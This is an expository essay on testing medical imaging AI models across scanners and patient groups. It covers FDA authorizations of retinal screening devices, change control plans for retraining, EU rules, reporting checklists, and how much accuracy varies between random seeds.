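### Simulating a new scanner

Labeled images from a new scanner are often hard to get, so researchers have tried to imitate them, usually by changing the brightness, contrast or sharpness of existing images. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (May 2026), Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues instead trained a network to generate the image another scanner might have taken of the same patient. The network compresses an image into hidden values that should capture the patient's anatomy, then rebuilds the image from those values with the scanner label switched.

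The researchers trained classifiers of three designs, with three seeds each, to grade breast density on mammograms from one scanner. They compared the change in AUC on simulated images with the real change on three other scanners. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 26 of the 27 combinations of design, seed and scanner. But performance mostly fell on the new scanners, so always guessing "worse" would also have been right most of the time.

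The simulation also underestimated the size of the changes, particularly on the 2000D scanner. The table gives the average error in the predicted change in AUC. The last column shows the simple alteration, such as more contrast, that came closest for each scanner.

| New scanner | Simulated scanner images | Best simple alteration |
|---|---|---|
| 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Lorad | 0.007 | 0.004 |
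| Clearview | 0.003 | 0.013 |

Only on the Clearview was the simulation clearly better.

The chest X-ray results are stronger. When pneumonia classifiers trained on one of two scanner types were tested on the other, performance fell in one direction and rose in the reverse direction, and the simulation predicted both changes. Its predicted changes had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ones, compared with 0.30 for the best simple alteration. But much of that 0.93 may come from the gap between the two directions. The rank correlation, which depends less on that gap, was 0.49. These figures pool designs, seeds and directions, so they don't show whether the method could pick the better of two seeds.

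To train the generating network, a developer also needs images from the new scanner, though not their diagnoses. The method therefore works only for scanners that are already in use somewhere. It seems most useful for deciding which scanners to test first on real patients.

### Conditions that nobody tested

No finite set of tests can cover every condition a model will meet. Four cameras, three age bands, two sexes and three stages of disease make 72 combinations, and testing 1,390 people in each would take about 100,000 patients. In the 2020 preprint, D'Amour and colleagues showed theoretically that, for a simple kind of network with random weights, someone who knows the weights can find a small shift in the inputs that triples the model's error. The same shift barely affects another model of equal accuracy with different random weights. A test suite built around one model's weaknesses may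 miss those of its successor. Such a shift is a worst case, because real cameras aren't designed to exploit a particular model.

Van Calster and colleagues fully accept the objection. They argue that even good results in dozens of places can't guarantee good results in the next, and that no model is ever validated once and for all. They recommend testing the model locally before use, monitoring it afterward and updating it when its performance declines.

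Local testing can include a silent trial, in which the model runs on real patients but nobody acts on its output, so its errors don't affect their care. *The silent trial* describes one for a model meant to detect obstructed kidneys in ultrasound images. The model performed much worse than in earlier tests. The new patients were younger, more of the obstructions were on the right side, and the images looked different even though they were processed in the same way.

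Monitoring has to continue after that because equipment changes. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) warn in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* that a new scanner or an update to its image-processing software can alter a model's clinical performance even when its AUC does not fall. The share of patients flagged is the easiest measure to monitor because it doesn't require diagnoses, and it was enough to reveal the badly set threshold in London within two weeks.

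A fall in sensitivity takes much longer to notice. The London study found 73 cancers among 9,266 women, so collecting 139 would take about 17,600 screenings. The results also varied considerably from week to week. Cancers that both the model and the doctors missed may not be diagnosed until years later. For rare diseases, monitoring is a weak substitute for testing a known device in advance, and works best as protection against unforeseen changes.

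A model that helps patients can also seem inaccurate because doctors act on its predictions. If alerts lead doctors to prevent kidney injuries, fewer flagged patients will be injured, and the model will seem to overestimate risk. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment. A hospital that responded by lowering the scores could stop flagging the patients the alerts had been helping.

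## Regulatory approval, and retraining after approval

In the United States, regulators authorize a particular version of a medical device for stated users, patients and equipment. They don't certify the training pipeline that produced it, so an authorization is no evidence about the next model from the same pipeline. However, a fairly new arrangement, the change control plan, lets a manufacturer retrain an authorized device and release the new version without another application.

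### What the retinal authorizations name

Software that detects diabetic retinopathy without a specialist reading the photograph is a good case to follow because its regulatory records are public and name the cameras. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first such device, IDx-DR, in April 2018 through its De Novo pathway, which is for devices with nothing comparable on the market. Later products used the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device*, a copy of the FDA's records from the consulting firm Innolitics, lists eight authorizations up to July 2026.

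| Date | Device | Cameras named |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | IDx-DR | Topcon NW400 |
| August 2020 | EyeArt | Canon CR-2 AF, Canon CR-2 Plus AF |
| June 2021 | IDx-DR | Topcon NW400 |
| June 2022 | IDx-DR v2.3 | Topcon NW400 |
| November 2022 | AEYE-DS | Topcon NW400 |
| June 2023 | EyeArt v2.2.0 | Both Canon cameras, Topcon NW400 |
| April 2024 | AEYE-DS | Topcon NW400, Optomed Aurora |
| July 2026 | iPredict-DR | iCare DRSPlus |

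In eight years, these devices have gained authorization for only five camera models. The 2018 decision, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, covers software version 2.0.0 for use in adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. The decision warns clinics to use only images from the Topcon camera. That restriction is sensible given how the 2020 retinal models behaved on a fifth camera.

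The federal rule for this class of device, in eCFR's *Title 21*, requires manufacturers to run clinical tests that measure sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals. If a patient contributes several images, the analysis can't treat them as independent without a good reason. The manufacturer must also measure how much results vary with the user and the camera, and write a protocol defining the size of technical change that could affect safety or effectiveness. The rule does not mention random seeds or repeated training, and it does not require separate accuracy figures by race, sex or age.

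Manufacturers meet the requirement on users and cameras partly with precision studies, in which operators photograph the same people repeatedly. For IDx-DR, three operators with two Topcon cameras photographed 24 people ten times each, and the results agreed 99.6% of the time. The newest device, iPredict-DR, was less consistent. FDA (2026) reports that when one operator photographed the same eye twice, the results matched for 94.67% of 600 pairs. Across three operators, the results agreed 91% of the time. The study's threshold for success was 80%.

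A precision study tests the same model on new photographs. A manufacturer could also test a second model, trained with the same pipeline but a different seed, on the old photographs, which would require no new patients. The FDA's public summaries for these devices report no such comparison, though the confidential applications may include one. EyeArt combines several algorithms, which may make it less dependent on any one seed, but its summary doesn't describe how the company trained them.

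### Evidence for a new camera

Two manufacturers have each added a camera to an authorized device, and both enrolled new patients to do it. The EyeArt study enrolled 246 people at six sites that had supplied no training data (FDA, 2023). Its accuracy analysis covered 336 eyes of 171 people, photographed with both the Canon and Topcon cameras. Two studies of AEYE-DS with the handheld Aurora camera enrolled 317 and 362 people (FDA, 2024). The company used the same algorithm on the Aurora as on the originally authorized camera.

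| Device and camera | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| EyeArt, Canon | 95.9% | 86.4% |
| EyeArt, Topcon | 94.4% | 91.1% |
| AEYE-DS, Topcon (earlier study) | 93% | 91% |
| AEYE-DS, Aurora, first study | 92% | 94% |
| AEYE-DS, Aurora, second study | 93% | 89% |

The EyeArt design is better than the 2020 experiment's for judging a camera's effect. The Canon and Topcon cameras photographed the same eyes, so differences between patients can't explain a difference in results. EyeArt gave slightly fewer false alarms on the added Topcon camera (22 of 248 healthy eyes) than on the original Canon cameras (34 of 250).

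The AEYE-DS studies compare different groups of people, and only about 12% of participants had the disease. The 95% intervals for sensitivity on the Aurora therefore run from about 80% to 97%. These results are reasonable evidence that the algorithm works on the camera, but they would not reveal a drop in sensitivity of a few percentage points.

A software change has required less new evidence than a new camera. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* describes an update that replaced the software's image-quality check. The manufacturer tested the update on stored data from 850 participants in its original trial. Sensitivity went from 87.37% to 87.69% and specificity from 89.53% to 90.07%. Eyenuk tested the new version of its EyeArt software on data from 655 participants in an earlier trial, as well as in the new camera study.

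Reusing a trial allows a fair comparison of two versions, since both are tested on the same patients. The comparison becomes less reliable with every reuse, because a company that keeps choosing models on the same patients will partly select those that scored well by chance. The totals can also hide changes in individual patients' results. Neither summary reports how many patients received a different result from the new version, although this would be easy to count from the stored images.

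The subgroup results are also weakened by small numbers. AEYE-DS showed no significant difference by race or ethnicity, but the first Aurora study had only about 82 Black participants. If 12% of them had the disease, the sensitivity estimate for that group would come from about ten people, and one missed case would lower it by about ten percentage points. The EyeArt camera study had 18 Black participants and one Asian participant. The iPredict-DR trial was larger, with 192 Black and 72 Asian participants, but its public summary gives no accuracy figures for either group.

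### Change control plans

A manufacturer normally needs a new application before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress made an exception for changes that follow a plan the FDA has already authorized. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain for an AI device. The FDA issued an updated final version in August 2025 with the same basic structure. Both are recommendations, so a manufacturer can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

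A plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a modification protocol, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The protocol gives the methods for making and testing the changes, including acceptance criteria fixed in advance. It should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and how the manufacturer will deliver updates. The consultancy StarFish Medical says the retraining part describes which components of the model may change and what will trigger retraining. It warns that the FDA is unlikely to authorize a plan that describes changes only in general terms.

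The 2024 guidance calls an authorized plan a "technological characteristic" of the device. The FDA therefore authorizes one version of the device and a procedure for producing later versions. It doesn't examine each new model before the model reaches patients. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a summary of the 2025 version, notes that some modifications still require a new submission, including changes outside the plan and changes that fail its acceptance criteria.

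The law also limits how far a series of updates can lower the standard for other products. A competitor claiming equivalence to a device with a plan must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, as it was before any changes under the plan.

Under the 2024 guidance, test data should represent the intended patients in features such as race, ethnicity, sex, age and severity of disease, and should generally come from several sites that didn't supply the training data. The protocol should also keep the device safe and effective across the intended populations. These recommendations are useful, but they don't set a minimum score for each group. A test set that matches the population can still contain very few people with dark skin. FDA (2025), a broader draft guidance on AI devices, came out for comment in January 2025. It shows manufacturers what the agency is considering but doesn't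 replace final guidance.

The guidance doesn't mention random seeds in its definition of a plan or in its outline of what the plan should contain. The outline also doesn't include a recommendation that manufacturers run the retraining procedure more than once before authorization. The closest the guidance comes to covering repeated training is its definition of tuning data, which developers use to evaluate "a small number of trained AI models" and choose a design. A developer could do that without measuring how much results vary between seeds.

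There is little evidence so far that retinal devices use these plans. The FDA's database lists none for EyeArt v2.2.0 or the 2022 version of AEYE-DS, and 510k Database, which copies the agency's records, lists none for IDx-DR v2.3 or the 2021 version of IDx-DR. Three of those four authorizations came before the 2022 law, so they are weak evidence of what manufacturers will do now. The public summaries for the 2024 and 2026 authorizations don't mention a plan either.

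### Four retrainings and a minimum score

If a manufacturer's plan allows retraining on data from recent patients, each retrained model is a new random draw from the models the training pipeline could produce, even if the new patients closely resemble the old ones.

In a made-up example, models from a training pipeline have an average accuracy of 75% in one patient group, with a true between-seed standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest acceptable accuracy is 72%, which is 1.5 standard deviations below average. If accuracy follows a normal distribution, about 6.7% of models fall below this minimum. The chance that four independent retrainings all stay above it is 0.933⁴, or about 76%, so the chance that at least one falls below it is about 24%.

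The result depends heavily on the standard deviation.

| True standard deviation between seeds | One model below 72% | At least one of four below 72% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 2 points | 7% | 24% |
| 3 points | 16% | 50% |

Nobody has good estimates of this number for medical patient groups. The best estimates for ordinary photographs were far below 1 point, even on unfamiliar images, while the tissue networks had a standard deviation of 4.9 points at the unseen hospital. The 24% would also change if extra data raised the average over time, or if retrainings were not independent. A manufacturer that starts each retraining from the previous model's weights will probably get models that resemble each other.

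Testing each new model on the patient group, and releasing it only if it scores at least 72%, gives imperfect protection because the score only estimates true accuracy. With 100 test patients, the score has a standard error of about 4.4 points, more than twice the standard deviation of 2 points between seeds that the next table assumes. The table's last column also assumes that the manufacturer replaces each rejected model, and tests every model on new patients, until it has released four.

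| Test patients in the group | Inadequate models rejected | Adequate models rejected | At least one of four releases below 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 100 | 58% | 25% | 15% |
| 400 | 64% | 12% | 11% |
| 1,600 | 74% | 5% | 7% |

Even with 1,600 patients, the check misses about a quarter of the inadequate models. Most of the models it misses have a true accuracy only slightly under 72%, so the harm from missing them is small. The check is much better at stopping a model whose accuracy has dropped to 65%, which would pass less than 1% of the time with 400 patients.

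A stricter rule would require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above the floor. With 1,600 patients, a model would need to score about 74.2% to pass. Hardly any inadequate models would pass, but the manufacturer would also reject about 31% of the adequate ones. For a group with only 100 patients, a model would need to score almost 81%, which makes the rule impractical.

A plan should also say what happens after a failure, so that the manufacturer can't keep testing new seeds on the same 100 patients until one passes by chance. The plan could limit the number of attempts, require a new test set after each failure, or keep the old version in use. Keeping the old version is often safest, unless the model was being retrained because its performance had declined.

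### European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also applies to a specified device and its intended purpose. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organization designated by a national authority. The manufacturer must report planned changes that could affect the device's safety or performance to the notified body, which decides whether the changes need further assessment.

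The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for providers of high-risk AI, which includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. Providers must manage risks, use suitable and representative data, arrange human oversight and keep technical documents. These documents must describe how the provider trained and tested the system and how accurate it is for the particular groups of people it is meant for. The Act is more explicit about accuracy for particular groups than the US rule for retinal software.

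The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after sale, it exempts changes that the provider planned in advance and described in the original documents, much like the American change control plan. The Act also requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life, and a regulator could read this as covering retrained versions. But it doesn't require a provider to train the system several times or report how much the results vary.

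*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation continues to apply in the meantime, so retinal and skin software is still subject to review.

### Health-record models outside device review

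Some models that use health records never go through device review in the US, because federal law excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Software qualifies only if it does not analyze medical images or signals, supports a health professional's decision, and lets that professional review the basis for its recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

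Retinal and skin models can't use this exclusion because they analyze images. Whether a model like the kidney-injury predictor can use it is less clear. A doctor might be able to check an alert that lists the blood results behind it, but probably not a risk score alone from a recurrent network. Hospitals also build models for their own patients, and often oversee those models themselves.

In the EU, software that predicts disease in individual patients usually counts as a medical device, whether it reads images or records. However, the Medical Device Regulation lets a health institution make devices for its own use under lighter procedures if the devices meet the safety requirements and the institution can show that no equivalent product on the market would serve its patients.

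The lack of outside review matters most when a hospital retrains a model. Record-based models are easy to update because new patients enter the database every day, and hospitals have good reason to update them because the models depend on local routines. When researchers at the University of Michigan added trees to their kidney model, the gap between men and women nearly closed at Michigan but grew slightly among veterans. A hospital that checked only the overall score, or only its own patients, would have missed the increase among veterans.

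When no regulator asks for a protocol, the hospital has to write its own. It can give each model a version number, set aside recent patients' records for testing, and compare the old and new versions by patient group before switching. It should also count the patients whose alerts would change. The hospital can do all of this without knowing whether a change came from the seed or the new data.

### What reporting standards ask for

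Journals use reporting checklists to tell researchers what a study should disclose. The checklists aren't law, but regulators and hospitals rely on published studies, so a missing item can leave them without information the researchers had.

*Checklist for Evaluation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Reports in Dermatology* (Daneshjou, Barata and colleagues, 2021) lists 25 items that cover many of the problems stress tests are meant to detect, including pen markings, skin tone, images from several makers' equipment, outside test sets and conditions absent from training. Under the checklist, studies should also describe the algorithm's development in enough detail for others to replicate it. No item covers the seed or results from repeated training, so a study could satisfy all 25 by reporting a single model that performed well because of its seed.

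Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 standard for studies of clinical prediction models, researchers should describe how they built the model and report performance with confidence intervals, including in important patient groups. STARD-AI, from 2025, covers studies of the accuracy of AI diagnostic tests and focuses on the test being evaluated. Neither has a checklist item for reporting results across several seeds.

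CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, comes closer. Under its 2020 version, researchers should report how they set the model's starting weights, how many models they trained and how they chose the final one. Those answers would show whether a reported model was the only one or the best of fifty, but not how the other forty-nine performed on a new camera or in a small patient group. Researchers could add that information in one table of each model's score in every group.

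### Testing the device or the pipeline

Manufacturers have good reasons to want regulators to judge only the finished device. It is the only model from the training pipeline that will be used on patients, and testing it on the right cameras and patient groups is the most direct way to learn how it performs. A pipeline that usually produces poor models can still produce a good one, and if that model was tested soundly, rejecting it because of the others would not protect anyone.

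Cost is another reason. Training a large network ten times may be expensive, and FDA policy is to ask for the least burdensome evidence that will answer a regulatory question. Frequent reviews would also slow down useful updates. Sitek, Ahn and colleagues (2021) make this argument about PET scans in *Artificial Intelligence in PET*. Several of them worked for equipment makers, including GE, Canon and Philips. They point out that if approval depends on the training data, retraining on new data would invalidate the approval, and companies and regulators would face "incessant re-approval cycles".

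In the same paper, Sitek and colleagues treat underspecification as a serious commercial problem. They acknowledge that developers can't easily tell which of several similar models will work in practice, and that testing on varied data helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. They propose closer monitoring after release. Monitoring is necessary, but it is slow to reveal a loss of sensitivity, especially in a small patient group.

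For a locked model with no change control plan, the manufacturers' argument seems to me only partly right, because a regulator still needs to know how many models the company tried and whether it used the final test patients' results to choose among them.

 

The case for pipeline evidence is much stronger when the authorization includes a plan for retraining, because the FDA is allowing the release of models that don't exist yet. Testing the first model can't show how much later ones will vary. A manufacturer could find out how much they vary by running its retraining procedure ten times on its existing data and reporting every model's score for each camera and patient group.

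These results would also make later checks easier to interpret. Suppose a retrained model scores 70% on 100 patients from the group in the earlier example, where the average is 75% and the floor is 72%. If the true standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, the low score is mostly noise. The chance that the model is really below the floor is only about 12%, and testing it on more patients would be justified. If the standard deviation is 4 points, the chance is about 40%, and withholding the update would probably be justified.

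Ten training runs with different seeds can't reliably show how much performance varies for very small patient groups. They also can't reveal faults that every model shares or show how future training data will differ from today's. A regulator could therefore ask for the ten runs when it authorizes the retraining plan and still require a test of the exact model before each release.
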